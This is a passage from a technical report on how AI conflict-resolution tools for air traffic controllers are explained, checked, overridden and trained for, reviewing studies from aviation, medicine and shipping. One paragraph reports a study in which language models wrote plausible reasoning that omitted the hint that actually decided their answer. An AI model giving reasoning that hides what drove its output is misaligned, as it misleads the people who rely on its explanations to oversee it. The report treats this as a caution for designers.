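Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the tool. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experts, and everyone to need less when time is short. It also says that users who trust a tool may accept less detail, while those with low trust may ask for more. This is a sensible description of users, but it would be risky as a design rule. Ines trusts the tool more than Mara does, so the rule would give her less detail, even though she is the one who needs the line about weather.

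The project called ARTIMATION tested how much detail controllers want. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three displays of solutions from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of routes and improves them over repeated rounds of selection and change:

- The black box showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between aircraft.
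- The heat map added the routes the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller waited.

The participants were 11 experienced controllers, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. (The article's abstract swaps the two numbers.) For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew their own solution and answered questions. Each display came with three conflicts, the first for practice.

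Participants understood the black box significantly better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either the storyboard or the heat map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated their understanding of how the tool had produced its solution at 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, though differences this small could be chance in such a small group. The students' ratings fell in the same order. Afterwards, all 11 experts and six of the ten students said they preferred the black box. They found it quicker to use, and experts worried that the heat map would cover other information on the radar.

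These results are consistent with the TAPAS trials, where controllers wanted one solution and a few figures, but both sets of results rest on participants' opinions. Participants handled one conflict at a time, with no other traffic to manage, and most thought the tool was unnecessary for conflicts between only two aircraft. Although the experts did not prefer the heat map, some students liked that it left them room to choose another route because of weather the algorithm had not considered.

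*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) later compared the heat map with the black box, leaving out the storyboard. The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and estimated workload from the ratio between two brain rhythms. The article reports that the heat map reduced workload and made participants more willing to use the tool. These results are not independent evidence, because the participants were the same 21 people from ARTIMATION.

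The result on willingness also conflicts with the earlier article. Both articles measured willingness by combining the same two questions, on whether participants liked the interface and whether they would like to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues found that the black box scored significantly higher (p = 0.033), while Cartocci and colleagues found that the heat map did (p = 0.048). Until someone checks the discrepancy against the project's published raw data, neither result is a safe basis for a design.

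The workload result has no such contradiction, but the effect was small, with the choice of display accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the EEG measure. Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to grasp, or that participants examined it less carefully. Data on speed and accuracy might have shown which explanation was right, but the published version of *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* lists their absence as a limitation.

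Evidence from other fields is somewhat more encouraging. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for experiments in safety-critical work that compared more and less transparent automation. The 17 they found were mostly military, and only two came from civil aviation. The benefits depended on what people had to do and how the information reached them:

- **More information helped** when people had to judge a tool's proposals. In three experiments, they made more accurate decisions about whether to accept them. In a nuclear control room, operators' awareness improved when the system announced which equipment had failed and why, but not when it announced only what had failed.
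- **It often did nothing** when people only monitored. Several experiments in which participants watched a robot or a self-driving vehicle found no gain in situation awareness.
- **It cost time or effort** in a few cases. One experiment found slower responses to proposals, and two found higher workload, one of which the researchers put down to extra text.

The nuclear experiments also suggest that placement matters. Operators responded faster and noticed more problems when information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled. When it appeared on separate displays, they noticed fewer problems and checked less. The automation also differed between these experiments, so placement may not fully explain the results. Still, putting the explanation on the radar display, beside aircraft A, is a simple precaution.

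The three experiments on judging proposals most closely match a controller using a tool at EASA's level 1B. Unlike MAHALO and ARTIMATION, they measured whether people rejected wrong proposals as well as whether they accepted right ones. But 12 of the 17 experiments in the review used people who were not experts in the task. Experienced controllers can often judge a turn at a glance, so they may gain less.

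Controllers differ, so under EXP-14 users should be able to customise a tool's level of detail where customisation is possible. EASA describes three ways to set the level: the designer fixes a default, users choose their own setting, or the tool adapts to the situation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies on autonomous ships, proposes the third. Its framework would estimate the operator's state and adjust what to explain and when. This is attractive for busy periods, but when no warning appears, the controller cannot tell whether there is nothing to warn about or the tool has withheld a warning because the controller is busy. Facts that could change the decision should therefore stay on the display at every setting.

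Designers who let controllers choose between prototypes should also interpret the ratings with care. Vaiopoulos (2023), in *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, showed visual explanations to 15 active Maastricht controllers, using still pictures of traffic. The controllers could follow the automation's plans and reasoning, but their evaluations correlated with their general attitudes to new technology, so a high rating may partly reflect which controllers took part.

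### When the explanation appears

Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when the explanation becomes available, and under EXP-16, the applicant should let users request an explanation or more detail. During operations, EASA distinguishes between explaining before, during and after a decision or action. Information with a short-term effect should generally come beforehand, so that the user is not startled and has time to react. In EASA's example, the crew of an aircraft that can lower its own landing gear need to know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. Longer-term strategic information can come while the tool acts. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait until afterwards.

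For aircraft A and B, the right timing depends on the level of automation. At level 1B, the controller has up to eight minutes, so the diagram can appear with the advisory and the text can open on request. At level 2A, the controller has 30 seconds to stop the turn, so the turn and the predicted separation have to appear immediately, and anything that takes longer to read can wait until the conflict is over.

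Participants in ARTIMATION liked the idea of explanations on demand, which keep the screen clear. But people ask for an explanation only when they suspect a problem. Users in the TAPAS trials rarely went back to explanations once they felt they understood the tool, and neither Ines nor Paul would have opened one. Details of the calculation can safely be shown only on a click, but any fact that would show the advisory to be unsuitable should be on the main display, where a short note such as "Weather not considered" is enough.

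Longer explanations fit quieter periods. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* recommends giving information when there are no conflicts and the workload is lower. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline on which controllers and instructors can replay an agent's decisions after a scenario. For each conflict, it shows how the agent classified the problem, which strategy it selected from a ranked list and how it changed the flight plans. That would be far too much detail during live traffic, but it suits a review of whether the agent's choices match expert judgement.

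### Whether the explanation is true

Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task. A clear, brief and well-timed explanation can still be wrong about the tool. A wrong explanation is worse than none, because it gives the controller a false mental model and the confidence to rely on it.

The risk is greatest when the explanation comes from something other than the tool. Developers often cannot read the reasons for an output from a neural network, so they train a simpler model to imitate it and present that model's reasoning. The flow-management tool in the TAPAS trials used a decision tree this way. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the simpler model and the tool give the same output.

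Suppose a developer runs the tool and its imitation on 1,000 test conflicts, and they recommend the same turn in 940, so fidelity is 94%. In the 80 conflicts that involve a climbing aircraft, they agree only 32 times, or 40%. In the other 920 they agree 908 times, or nearly 99%. The explanations are reliable for level traffic and mostly worthless for climbing traffic, and the controller cannot see the difference. As with calibration, the developer has to calculate fidelity for each type of traffic. Fidelity is also worth calculating for the cases where the tool was wrong, because an imitation that works better than the tool will produce a sensible reason for a bad turn.

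High fidelity does not prove that the reason is correct. Imagine that every test conflict has storms to the left of aircraft A, and that the imitation follows the rule "turn away from the storms". The imitation and the tool both recommend a right turn every time, so fidelity is 100%. The explanation is still false, and it is the same mistake that Paul made. Developers can check the reason by changing the factor that the explanation names. If they remove the storms and the tool still recommends the right turn, the storms were not the reason.

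Explanations written by language models need this check even more, because they read so well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and neither was explaining air traffic, but the experiment shows that a model can write plausible reasoning that omits what decided its answer. If a language model writes the text beside aircraft A, it is safer to let it rephrase only values that the conflict tool has recorded, such as the 6.5 miles, and to check the sentence against those values automatically. The model should not infer why the tool chose the turn.

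Building the explanation from the tool's own steps is more reliable. For example, the replay timeline in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* displays the strategies the agent actually selected. ARTIMATION's heat map also drew on the algorithm's own search, although a blank area may only mean that the algorithm never explored it. The path planner developed by Zou and colleagues goes furthest, because an engineer can follow every step of its search and see which limits ruled out each alternative.

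This approach restricts the choice of software, and some developers will not want to give up a neural network that performs better. It also leaves unresolved whether controllers would understand the tool. Zou and colleagues distinguish between an algorithm that people can inspect and one that they understand, and they did not test their planner with controllers. Mara could look at an accurate search tree and still misjudge what the tool will do when the next aircraft starts to climb.

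## Procedures for checking, overriding and taking over from the tool

Even when the display shows a good explanation, the controller needs a procedure that sets out what to check, in what order and by when, and who acts if the advisory is wrong.

### From advisory to result

At EASA's level 1B, the controller checks the 15-degree advisory before accepting, modifying or rejecting it. The controller then watches whether aircraft A turns and whether its predicted distance from B grows as expected.

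The controller should check against information that the tool did not supply, because rereading the tool's diagram would repeat any error in it. For aircraft A, the controller could look for a third aircraft along the new heading and compare the heading with the weather display.

A controller who changes the turn to 20 degrees has created a new solution, so the procedure should require it to go through conflict detection before the controller issues it to the pilot. The tool also has to handle a rejection, or it might plan the rest of the traffic as if A were going to turn. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* includes a design objective that the tool be able to "process and act upon" a rejected proposal.

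The steps change as the tool gains authority:

| Step | Tool proposes | Tool acts after approval | Tool acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory appears | With the conflict | With the exact message the tool will send | With a countdown to sending |
| Independent check | Before speaking to the pilot | Before clicking | Before the countdown ends |
| Accept, modify or reject | The controller gives the instruction, changes it or ignores it | One click sends the turn, and the controller can edit or cancel it first | Doing nothing accepts the turn, and the controller must stop it to change it |
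| Watch the result | The pilot's spoken reply, then the track | The data-link reply, then the track | The same, and that a vetoed turn did not go out |

Having to speak an instruction gives the controller a second chance to notice something odd about it, and sending it with a single click removes that chance. If a turn goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it, a controller who is busy elsewhere approves it without looking, and the log entry is the same as if they had checked the turn and agreed.

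The highest mode of CODA, the assistant described earlier, addresses this problem. Veyrié and colleagues put lines on its timeline to mark when a task is due for review or execution, and the display shows what will happen if the controller does nothing. The controller can veto or reclaim a task until a defined point. But CODA leaves any flight in a suspected conflict to the controller, so its designers would not use a veto for aircraft A.

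### Judging before or after seeing the advisory

The controller can read the advisory and then check it, or make a plan first and compare it with the advisory. Planning first may reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts shifted their assessments towards an AI's output, and did so more under time pressure. To let controllers plan first, the display could show the conflict but hide the tool's solution until they have entered their own.

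Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before accepting advice. Medicine already used them when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed pictures of meals to 199 people online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to commit to an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice.

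When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing raised correct choices from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference. One likely reason is that forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes.

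Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a procedure.

Later tests with medical professionals are less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in stages from 90% to zero. In the last stage, the group that judged first got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial judgments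 had not become less accurate, so they must have abandoned right answers after seeing wrong advice. Only six of the 48 participants reported, without prompting, that the AI had got worse.

That test was harsh, with a rapid collapse and, in the last stage, sounds that did not match the pictures. It still shows a gap in the argument for judging first, because people who have formed their own view may doubt themselves before they doubt a tool with a good reputation.

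*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors and an assistant based on GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, while those who judged first scored 82% and took 688 seconds. Neither difference was significant. Six of the 43 doctors told to judge first did not fully follow the instructions, and excluding them raised the time for judging first to 723 seconds and made the difference in time significant. If some doctors skip steps in a supervised one-hour session, controllers will probably do so on a busy shift.

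The assistant's opinion was meant to be independent, but it also seemed to shift towards the doctor's answer, which the assistant had received along with the case. A tool for controllers should therefore calculate its advisory before it receives the controller's plan.

Other results are mixed:

- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.
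- Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had better results with 214 people doing writing tasks. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced over-reliance without adding mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although users thought it more helpful, and combining the two questions may have been counterproductive.
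- A meta-analysis of lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found that judging first added about 78 seconds per case, while showing the AI's marks from the start saved about 11. Neither figure was statistically significant.

Judging first also does little to help a controller like Paul, whose plan matches the tool's. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had already made a choice spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. A single question about what the tool has left out might help more, but none of these studies tested it on controllers.

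In quiet periods, it is worth having controllers form their own judgement before they see the tool's advisory, partly because this keeps them practising their own solutions. The evidence does not support making this compulsory for every advisory, or relying on it to detect a faulty tool.

### What a human check is worth

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options.

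Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when people were better at the task (0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

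*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the newest analysis, covers only generative AI and used AI agents to find and read the studies. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but, in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the new one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Results were also better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. These are correlations between studies that differ in many other ways, so they do not prove that explanations or divided work caused the improvement.

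Few of these tasks resemble air traffic control, and average performance is not the same as safety. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 advisories, of which 980 are right. A controller corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones but replaces 30 right ones with poorer solutions, so the share of right decisions falls from 98% to 96.2%. If the 12 wrong advisories would have brought aircraft too close together and the 30 replacements only added a few miles, the check was well worth having. If some of the replacements created new conflicts, the check may not have been worthwhile. Anyone who relies on a human check as a safeguard has to count both the wrong advisories that controllers correct and the right ones that they replace with poorer solutions.

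Controllers should concentrate on information that they have and the tool lacks. For aircraft A, that is the weather. The tool is probably better than the controller at calculating the 6.5 miles, but there must still be a safeguard against errors in the calculation. A separate conflict alert is likely to be more dependable for that than a controller judging the geometry by eye.

### When checking everything stops being possible

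Suppose a full check takes 25 seconds. At 40 advisories an hour, checking takes 1,000 seconds, or 28% of the controller's time. At 100 an hour, it takes 2,500 seconds, or 69%, and leaves about 18 minutes for radio calls, coordination and everything else. If the controller plans before each check and this adds 10 seconds, 40 advisories take 39% of the hour.

Shipping has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one remote operator to supervise six ships, inspecting each one for about 10 minutes every hour. Routine inspections would fill the hour, leaving no spare time to deal with problems.

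Controllers will break a procedure that requires a full check of all 100 advisories. Fully checking 20 and looking at the other 80 for five seconds each takes 900 seconds, or 25% of an hour. The full checks should go to advisories near storms or climbing aircraft, plus a few chosen at random so that some seemingly routine ones are also fully checked.

The tool's labels should not determine which advisories get a full check. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those where its safety net had raised a warning. Some of this difference must come from how difficult the images were. But if people spend the least time on whatever the tool labels routine,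 they are least likely to catch an error there.

### Low confidence, operating limits and cross-checks

Under objective EXP-18, EASA expects training and instructions to include procedures for warnings that confidence in an output is low or that conditions are outside the operating limits for which developers designed and tested the tool. These two warnings require different responses.

When the tool gives a low-confidence warning about one advisory, such as a 15-degree turn, the simplest rule is for the controller to treat that advisory as missing and solve the conflict from the radar display, without waiting for a better advisory. This works only if the confidence figure is calibrated for the current conditions.

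When the traffic leaves the tool's operating limits, any advisory may be wrong, and the tool may miss conflicts. The controller has to search for conflicts without it and tell the colleague on the sector and the supervisor, who may need to reduce the number of aircraft entering. The procedure should also state who decides when the tool can return to use. If storms drift in and out, the tool could go in and out of use every few minutes. CODA avoids this by using different thresholds for raising and lowering its level of automation, and by requiring a condition to last for a minimum time before it switches.

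EXP-19 adds that users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. For abnormal situations, EASA also wants the tool to identify the problem, its cause, a way to resolve it and the consequences. For example, a tool that gives clearances by voice should detect that its transmitter has failed and that aircraft are not receiving the clearances. The controller needs to know first that aircraft are not receiving clearances, and can usually learn the cause later.

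Under EASA's objective HF-04, the tool should be able to ask the user to validate its decisions when operating procedures require a cross-check. EASA bases this on the existing practice of having a second person check certain actions, which reduces errors and keeps both people aware of what is happening. The veto available at level 2A should not replace a required cross-check, because the countdown can expire without anyone having looked at the decision. For these decisions, the tool should wait for the user's approval.

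### A time budget for taking over

In the running example at level 3A, the storm alert comes five minutes before A and B would be closest. The tool has not turned either aircraft, so they will pass 3 miles apart unless the controller acts.

There are few published measurements of how long en-route controllers take to resume control from this kind of tool, so the times below are invented. A developer should replace them with times measured in simulation.

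| Step | Seconds | Time left before A and B are closest |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| Rebuild the picture of the traffic | 60 | 3 min 50 s |
| Decide what to do | 20 | 3 min 30 s |
| Instruct the pilot and hear the reply | 15 | 3 min 15 s |
| Pilot and aircraft respond | 20 | 2 min 55 s |

With eight minutes to go, a 15-degree turn would have added 3.5 miles to the distance between the aircraft. The gain is roughly proportional to the size of the turn and the time left. With 2 minutes 55 seconds left, 15 degrees adds only about 1.3 miles, and the aircraft pass 4.3 miles apart, which breaks the 5-mile rule. A turn of 30 degrees adds about 2.6 miles, so they pass 5.6 miles apart. The 15-degree advisory was right three minutes before the alert, but a controller who remembers it and uses it now will not keep the aircraft far enough apart.

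The 30-degree turn has to take effect at least 2 minutes 17 seconds before the closest point, which leaves a margin of 38 seconds. The controller needs 35 seconds to decide on and give instructions for one other urgent conflict, which would use up nearly all of that margin. If rebuilding the picture takes two minutes instead of one, the 30-degree turn comes too late. The controller would then need a sharper turn, which the storms might rule out, or a change of level, if another level is free.

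Taking over takes 125 seconds and the turn takes 137, so the alert must come at least 4 minutes 22 seconds before the closest point. If the slower controllers need an extra minute, it must come at least 5 minutes 22 seconds before, which is earlier than the alert in the example. Developers should plan for the slower controllers and for several conflicts at once, because a storm that makes the tool fail for one pair of aircraft will probably affect others.

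### How these procedures fail in practice

Routine acceptance is the hardest failure to see, because it causes no problems until the tool is wrong. One sign is that controllers accept odd advisories as quickly as ordinary ones. Another is that they almost stop modifying or rejecting advisories, even on days when the weather should have made some changes necessary. Under a judge-first procedure, they may also enter the same token plan each time just to reveal the advisory.

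When responsibility is unclear, an aircraft can receive two instructions, or none because each person assumed that the other or the tool had dealt with it. Zhang and colleagues list role confusion among the errors that remote ship operators can make when they take manual control. CODA's display originally had a column for unassigned tasks, but the designers removed it after feedback from controllers, so every task is now assigned to either the controller or the tool.

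Sharp turns and last-minute changes of level are signs that an alert came too late, even when the controller responded promptly. Zhang and colleagues divide takeover errors into taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over and taking over at the wrong time. Moving the alert earlier reduces late takeovers but usually produces more unnecessary ones, which appear in the records as controllers handing control straight back to the tool. If that happens often, controllers will start to disregard the alert, and the 10 seconds allowed for noticing it will no longer be realistic.

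## Training controllers before they use the tool

At EASA's level 2A, the controller in the running example has 30 seconds to stop the turn. That is too little time to read the tool's reasons for choosing it, so the controller has to rely on knowledge of the tool gained in training, which EASA calls "latent" explainability. Mara did this when the tool advised a turn towards the storms.

A latent explanation covers how the tool usually behaves, but not what it has just calculated for A and B. Controllers also forget it over time, and a software update can make it false, so they need refresher training.

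Training should teach controllers to predict roughly what the tool will advise before an advisory appears. For A and B, that is a turn that takes one behind the other with little extra distance. Controllers should also know in advance which traffic the tool handles badly, such as an aircraft about to climb. When the tool fails, the controller has to recognise the failure on the radar display, often while talking to another pilot, and act in time, for instance by turning B instead. Controllers can learn the tool's limits without being able to do this. A controller may write in an exam that the tool has no weather data and still accept a turn towards a storm on a busy afternoon, so the course needs simulator time as well as classroom work.

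### What controllers should know first

The course should open with what the tool is for, what it leaves to the controller and where it is unreliable. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reason for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the tool's general strengths and weaknesses and what its designers had optimised it for, much as they would want to know the standards of a colleague giving a second opinion. Controllers could benefit from the same information about the conflict tool. For example, it minimises extra distance, so it will sometimes propose a turn that saves half a mile but gives the controller more to monitor.

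There is little research on how best to introduce such tools to people without a technical background, as Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) point out in their own interview study with 12 health professionals and four students, *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*. One practical format is the human-AI card, a one-page summary that Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. It lists the tool's inputs, outputs, training data and objective, its average accuracy and that of people, and the kinds of case where its accuracy is unusually high or low. An invented card for the conflict tool might look like this:

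| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Radar tracks, flight plans, forecast wind |
| Not included | Storms; instructions that the controller has spoken but not entered |
| Output | Predicted conflicts, each with one advisory and the distance it should achieve |
| Training data | Two years of traffic in this sector, with few stormy days |
| Objective | At least 5 miles between aircraft, for the least extra distance |
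| Advisories that were right in testing | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| Both aircraft level, no storms nearby | 846 of 850 (99.5%) |
| One aircraft climbing or descending | 92 of 100 (92%) |
| Storms nearby | 42 of 50 (84%) |

The last three rows are the most useful. Of the 20 wrong advisories, 16 came from the 150 cases with storms or a change of level, so a controller who remembers those two conditions knows when most of the errors occur.

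The session on how developers built the tool can be short. It is meant to help controllers work out weaknesses that nobody has listed. For example, if they know that the training data predate a new route, they can guess that the tool's advisories on that route may be less reliable.

### Worked cases with full explanations

Training is the best place for the detailed explanations that controllers have no time for in live traffic. Users in the TAPAS trials valued these explanations for training, and Hurter and colleagues also suggested education and training as a research direction. In a worked case, the instructor pauses a recording of a conflict before the tool's output appears. The trainee decides what to do and predicts what the tool will advise, then sees the advisory, the full explanation and what happened next.

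The choice of cases matters. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar and colleagues (2021) gave 150 online workers questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could answer each question themselves or hand it to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group first studied nine examples that an algorithm had chosen as the most informative. For each example, they answered, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two contrasting cases, and wrote a rule for themselves about when to use the AI. Another group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

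The taught and untaught groups scored almost the same overall, at 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100 on a measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones. The taught group did better on questions they kept for themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answers during the test. Within the taught group, people who had written accurate rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. Careful readers may both write better rules and score higher, but asking trainees to write down a rule is still an easy way for an instructor to find out what they have learned.

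In the 2023 experiment, the lessons gave participants the rule directly. The participants, again online workers, had to say whether a blurred street picture contained a traffic light. An algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, participants judged one picture with the AI's help, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the general rule and looked through similar pictures. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

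Participants who took these lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who had the AI and its card but no lessons. Those who took a simpler course, with feedback but no general rules, were right 80.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no lessons. The lessons made no difference on a second task, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was far better than the participants at that task and its written explanations often already showed when its answers were uncertain.

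These were short tasks for people with no professional stake in them, but the method still suits the conflict tool. The two days on which A and B cross make a good pair of cases because the tracks and the advisory are identical and only the position of the storms changes. Paul, who thought the tool was avoiding the storms, would see from the second day that his theory is wrong. The instructor can then give him the rule that the tool chooses the same turn wherever the weather is.

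### Practice with seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that instructors deliberately place in a scenario. The main evidence for using them comes from simulated process control. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two faults out of ten for the others, who received feedback on which faults they had detected.

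The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. Most of the first group had learned to catch such faults from experiencing one miss, not from the warning. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the first difference is too large to be explained by chance.

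The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had not taught them to check diagnoses. In an earlier experiment, Bahner and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Controllers therefore need separate practice with the conflict tool's missed conflicts and its bad advisories. A course that includes only bad advisories may leave them just as likely to trust an empty alert list.

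One in five of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it. An instructor therefore can't assume that a controller who looked at the weather display took in what it showed. The instructor should ask the controller what was on it.

It is less clear how much instruction alone can do. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which people did better than a control group after they learned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output despite evidence against it, and were encouraged to verify the system. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both findings can be true if training makes the bias less common without removing it, just as it reduced missed faults without eliminating them. Controllers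 who have practised with seeded errors will still miss some, and the tool's safety case should allow for this.

### Replay and debriefing

A seeded error that nobody notices can do harm, because the trainee leaves the simulator believing the tool was right. Each run therefore needs a debriefing that covers every seeded error, including those the trainee handled well by luck.

The replay display in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* could help train controllers. The agent, Mallard, follows written rules, so it can record each step. It classifies a conflict by whether the aircraft are level or changing level, their relative speeds and the angle between their tracks. It then works down a ranked list of strategies for that class, simulating each one until it finds a plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

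The display has three views. The first shows the planned tracks of all aircraft in the sector. The second lists the instructions planned for one aircraft and the conditions that trigger and complete each one. For example, an aircraft might return to its route once it is more than 5 miles to the side of another. The third is the timeline of past decisions described earlier. In a pictured example, controllers can move ahead about 13 minutes to see one aircraft descend through another's level, while a lower panel shows the heights.

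An instructor could pause the timeline before Mallard chooses a strategy, ask the trainee to predict it, and then step through the search. The trainee would see that once Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right, it will not move it back to the left until the conflict has passed. The trainee would also see that Mallard takes the first safe plan it finds, so there may be a shorter route that it did not check. A controller who believes Mallard finds the best plan would look for a hidden reason for a long route when there is none.

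The developers have built prototypes but have not yet tested them with controllers, so the benefit for training is still a reasonable guess. The idea also depends on Mallard's design, which provides a list of strategies to replay that a neural network would not. If a second model imitated the network to supply a timeline of reasons, that timeline would need the fidelity checks described earlier.

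### A sample programme

This illustrative programme assumes experienced controllers, a tool at EASA's level 1B and the 2% error rate on the invented card. Each simulator run includes 20 occasions when the tool either gives an output or should have given one.

| Stage | Hours | What the controllers do | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | 1.5 | Study the card and describe how each limit would look on the radar display | None |
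| Development and data | 1 | Work out from the training data which traffic the tool may handle badly | None |
| Worked cases | 3 | Predict and explain the tool's output in 12 pairs of recorded conflicts | One in each pair |
| Simulator practice | 4.5 | Work six runs of 45 minutes with normal radio traffic | 5, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1 |
| Replay and debriefing | 3 | Review each run for half an hour | As in the run |
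| Test | 2 | Make 20 predictions, then work two runs with new traffic | 4 in the two runs |

The 16 errors in the practice runs are of four types, and each type appears four times:

- a turn towards a storm
- a missed conflict with an aircraft that is about to climb
- a false alert about an aircraft that the controller has already told to descend
- a predicted distance based on an old wind forecast

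At the real error rate of 2%, a trainee would need 800 occasions, or 30 hours in the simulator, to encounter 16 errors. The programme fits 16 errors into 4.5 hours by making them more frequent at first and less frequent later.

To pass, a controller has to make at least 16 correct predictions out of 20 and deal safely with all four errors in the test runs. The controller must also accept at least 33 of the 36 correct outputs or replace them with equally safe solutions. Without this last condition, someone could pass by rejecting every output.

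Four errors are limited evidence for this decision. A controller who catches 70% of errors has about a one in four chance of catching all four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), while one who catches 95% still has a 19% chance of missing at least one. So instructors should also look at the later practice runs, and give borderline candidates more test runs.

### Adapting the course to automation level and experience

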